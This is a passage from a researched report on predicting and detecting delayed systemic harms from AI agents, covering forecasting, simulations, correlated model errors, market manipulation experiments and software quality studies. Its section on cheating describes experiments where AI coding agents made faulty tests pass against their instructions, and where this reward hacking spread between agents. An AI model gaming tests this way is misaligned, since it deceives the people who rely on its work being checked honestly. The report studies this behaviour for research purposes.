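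Participants' accuracy so far in the tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so the tournament could not show that good short-term forecasters also give reliable long-term warnings. A policymaker therefore can't settle a disagreement about the year 2100 by relying on the forecasters who were right about 2025. The AI questions were also about capabilities rather than harm. Someone could correctly predict that AI would excel at mathematics without being able to predict its effect on rents.

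### Simulated societies

A newer approach uses language models in place of people. A researcher gives each model a character, such as a retired nurse with particular political views, and has the models answer questions or interact. The researcher can then change one thing, such as how a social media feed ranks posts, and run the simulation again. These simulations are cheap and allow experiments that would be unethical or impossible with real people.

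In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers can already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies. They also identify problems that still need to be solved, including that simulated people vary too little, tend to give the answers the researcher seems to want, and may behave unrealistically in new situations.

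There is some evidence that the method can predict people's answers. Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. But survey experiments measure how people respond to a message within minutes, while systemic harms depend on how millions of people and companies react to one another over years. Small errors in each simulated reaction could also add up.

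Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg looked for evidence on this harder problem in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of simulations in which language models interact. Many of the studies checked only whether the behaviour seemed believable to an observer, which is a weak test because language models are very good at producing believable text. Larooij and Törnberg also argue that language models could make simulations harder to learn from, because researchers can't easily see why a model acted as it did.

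A simulation of a future with many AI agents is even harder to validate, because no such society exists to compare it with. Until one does, a simulation, like a scenario, can suggest how a harm might develop, but there is little more reason to trust its numbers than to trust a story.

### Should policymakers prepare instead of predict?

If forecasts are this weak, policymakers might do better to rely on them less, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and institutions take time to change how they work. They recommend policies that build resilience, society's ability to cope with whatever happens, over policies that depend on one view of the future. They take systemic harms such as inequality and the loss of social trust seriously, and their disagreement is mainly about how to respond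 to uncertainty.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that too few AI forecasts have resolved to judge how well calibrated the forecasters are. They suggest using forecasts as defence planners use scenarios, to prepare for several possible futures without first agreeing on the odds. They also note that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a policymaker judge whether a particular decision would change that chance.

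The main reply is that resilience works best when a society notices the damage while it can still act, and some delayed harms are hard to reverse by the time anyone can see them. Even money is hard to return in full. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is right, the rent markup came to about $1.3 billion a year, while the class action has secured less than $360 million for renters. Lost influence could be even harder to recover because, according to Kulveit and colleagues, people would also have lost their means of demanding it back.

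The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early, on limited evidence, may adopt ineffective or unnecessary rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed to harm. Delayed harms make the dilemma worse because strong evidence of them comes late.

One way to manage the dilemma is to decide in advance what evidence would justify action. Sarma and colleagues recommend such triggers. For example, they suggest that planners should revise their assumptions if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. That trigger is based on capability, but a slow harm would need one based on conditions in society. A city could agree to investigate once a single program recommended rents for, say, a third of its apartments, but it would first have to start tracking that share.

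## What has been observed since AI agents came into wide use?

Most evidence that AI agents can cause system-wide harm still comes from laboratory experiments and simulations. Field evidence of delayed effects is mixed and comes mainly from software development, where every change leaves a dated record. Financial authorities have also issued warnings, mostly about what could happen.

### Why more agents may not cancel out one another's mistakes

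Independent mistakes tend to cancel out over many decisions, but Hammond and colleagues expected agents built on the same few models to make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly language models behave when they trade.

They split each trade into two parts. One part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and moves the price toward the true value. The other part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to an analyst's opinion. This second part may be sensible for a single trader, but if many traders share it, it can keep the price away from the true value.

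Suppose that each of N traders has a remainder with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two traders' remainders is ρ. The variance of the average remainder is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so the variance can't fall below ρσ².

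To estimate this floor, the researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. By the formula, using ten models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent. Using a thousand models instead of ten would reduce it very little further.

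The correlation was higher between models that did well on general tests of ability. This result is weak on its own, because seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with many more models. In one part of the study, 71 models answered a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from picking among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies.

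The two papers differ on whether it helps to buy models from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors on both of their multiple-choice datasets, though the effect was not statistically significant when 20 models rated résumés. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect, but with 21 pairs they could easily have missed a small one. Even in the larger datasets, the effect was only about 2 to 7 percentage points of extra agreement. Using several suppliers probably gives some protection, but far less than independent errors would.

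Choosing models by how they behave may work better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to measure how many patterns the writing of 38 models had in common. They then measured how often pairs of models failed in the same way on separate tests, after allowing for chance. The pairs with the least similar writing had about half as much correlated failure as the pairs with the most similar.

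Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated errors could affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random, had it rank the applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random. Correlated errors probably don't explain the whole difference, because every firm had the same job description and some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for it.

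### When shared information is wrong

Correlated behaviour can be useful if the agents have good information. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, AI models traded a single asset alongside traders who placed random orders. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI models replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely.

The researchers then showed every AI trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when all of them traded at random. Only 42% to 68% of orders, depending on the model, moved the price in the right direction, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

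This shows how one false story could mislead a whole market of AI traders, but not that AI traders are easier to mislead than people. The comments told the AI traders to trade on a lower estimate, and the random traders couldn't read those comments. Human traders might have believed them too. The market was also very simple, and the researchers ran each version only three to five times.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

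Laboratory work suggests that reward hacking, one of the unplanned behaviours that worried Chan and colleagues in 2023, can spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with a program that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

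In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could open a file containing their teammates' earlier work. Of the agents that saw a cheat labeled "accepted" in that file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents might treat the label as permission, or they might simply learn from the cheat how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. There is evidence for both. When the file also recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. A company that catches a cheat may therefore also need to remove it from the shared files, though Vaid did not test whether this works.

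Warnings from honest agents worked best early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when a teammate's cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did when it was labeled "accepted".

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

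But cheating did not always spread. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold for other tasks or other Claude models. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents used a single OpenAI model. But when the instructions for teams said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had any example to copy, planted or otherwise. The experiments show that cheating can spread, but not how often it does in real products.

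### Early speed and later costs in software

Two field studies led by Hao He looked for delayed harms in software. The first, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Most of the adopters began using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

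In the first month, the projects using Cursor added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have. After two months, this gain had disappeared. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and stayed high. The code's complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, also rose and stayed high. The increase was 42% in the main results but is given as 25% in the paper's discussion.

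This looks like a delayed harm, because the project gets its new code at once, but the difficulty comes later, when someone has to understand and change it. The researchers found that greater complexity slows later work. But they estimate that it would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity to cancel out the early gain, and the actual increase was much smaller. They think many developers probably also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Much of the extra complexity came from having more code. Projects using Cursor had code that was about 9% more complex than that of projects growing in a similar way.

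The second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), seems more reassuring at first. It followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per developer. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

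Meanwhile, the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. Counting reversals and quick fixes can reveal code that breaks soon after release, but it will miss working code that is hard to maintain, which is the problem the Cursor study found. The company's developers also used newer AI models, which may write simpler code. Measuring complexity at a company like this one would help explain the difference in results.

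It is also unclear how widely human review has declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, both before and after coding agents arrived. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of AI use. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it.

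### Why there is little evidence about effects on people

People may also lose skills if they leave too much work to AI. A worker might not notice the loss until the AI makes a mistake they can no longer catch. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points to satellite navigation as a precedent, citing research that links its use to a decline in specific skills.

AI's effect on how people learn and think may depend on how a product works. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people who rely on AI without guidance can learn less and think less critically, but that systems that prompt people to reason for themselves can strengthen their judgement.

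A convincing test of skill loss would randomly assign people to work with or without AI for a year or more, then test everyone without it. The trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe last only three to twelve weeks and mostly study loneliness, intimacy and emotional dependence on chatbots. Longer trials are hard to run because participants drop out. Those who stay may behave differently because they know researchers are recording them.

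Records of ordinary use can cover longer periods, but AI companies hold most of them, and such records can't show whether AI caused a change. Researchers can simulate users instead, but simulated users become less realistic as the period gets longer.

Even with good records, researchers have to consider the time between conversations. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of someone who brings up signs of mental health problems ten times. If this happens in one conversation, the person may be curious about the subject, but if it is spread over ten weekly conversations, the person could be in trouble.

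ImpactBench tests models in simulated conversations of six turns. Ten leading models avoided the harmful behaviour being tested only 53% of the time. This result describes how models respond in a laboratory setting, and six turns are too few to show how months of use affect a person.

### What developers disclose about their agents

Outside researchers could look for these harms more easily if developers published more about their agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, 240 entries in all, and found nothing for 135 of them. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

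Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results. But Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Nearly all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so even products from competing companies may have the same flaws.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent was involved in a harm. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable technical details that let websites recognise them, and six imitate the traffic of a person using a browser. If agents began to distort prices in an online market, for example, researchers might struggle to separate their activity from that of human customers.

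### Warnings from financial authorities

Financial regulators already look for risks that no single firm can see. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, said that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify risks to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Financial firms were already using agents for tasks such as fraud detection and customer service.

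The FSB proposed 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, covering governance, the management of AI systems from development onwards, cyber risk, and reliance on outside suppliers (TechInformed, *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). The FSB has since published the final version.

In August the chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey, issued a separate warning about the most advanced AI models (FSB, 2026). His letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors listed these models alongside economic weaknesses and growing debt in financial markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). The warning was about advanced models in general, so it provides little information about agents in particular.

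The 12 practices are for individual firms, but a firm that follows all of them could still have agents that react to news the same way its competitors' agents do. Ross and colleagues recommend directly measuring how similar different models' behavior is, much as regulators already track risks that many banks share.
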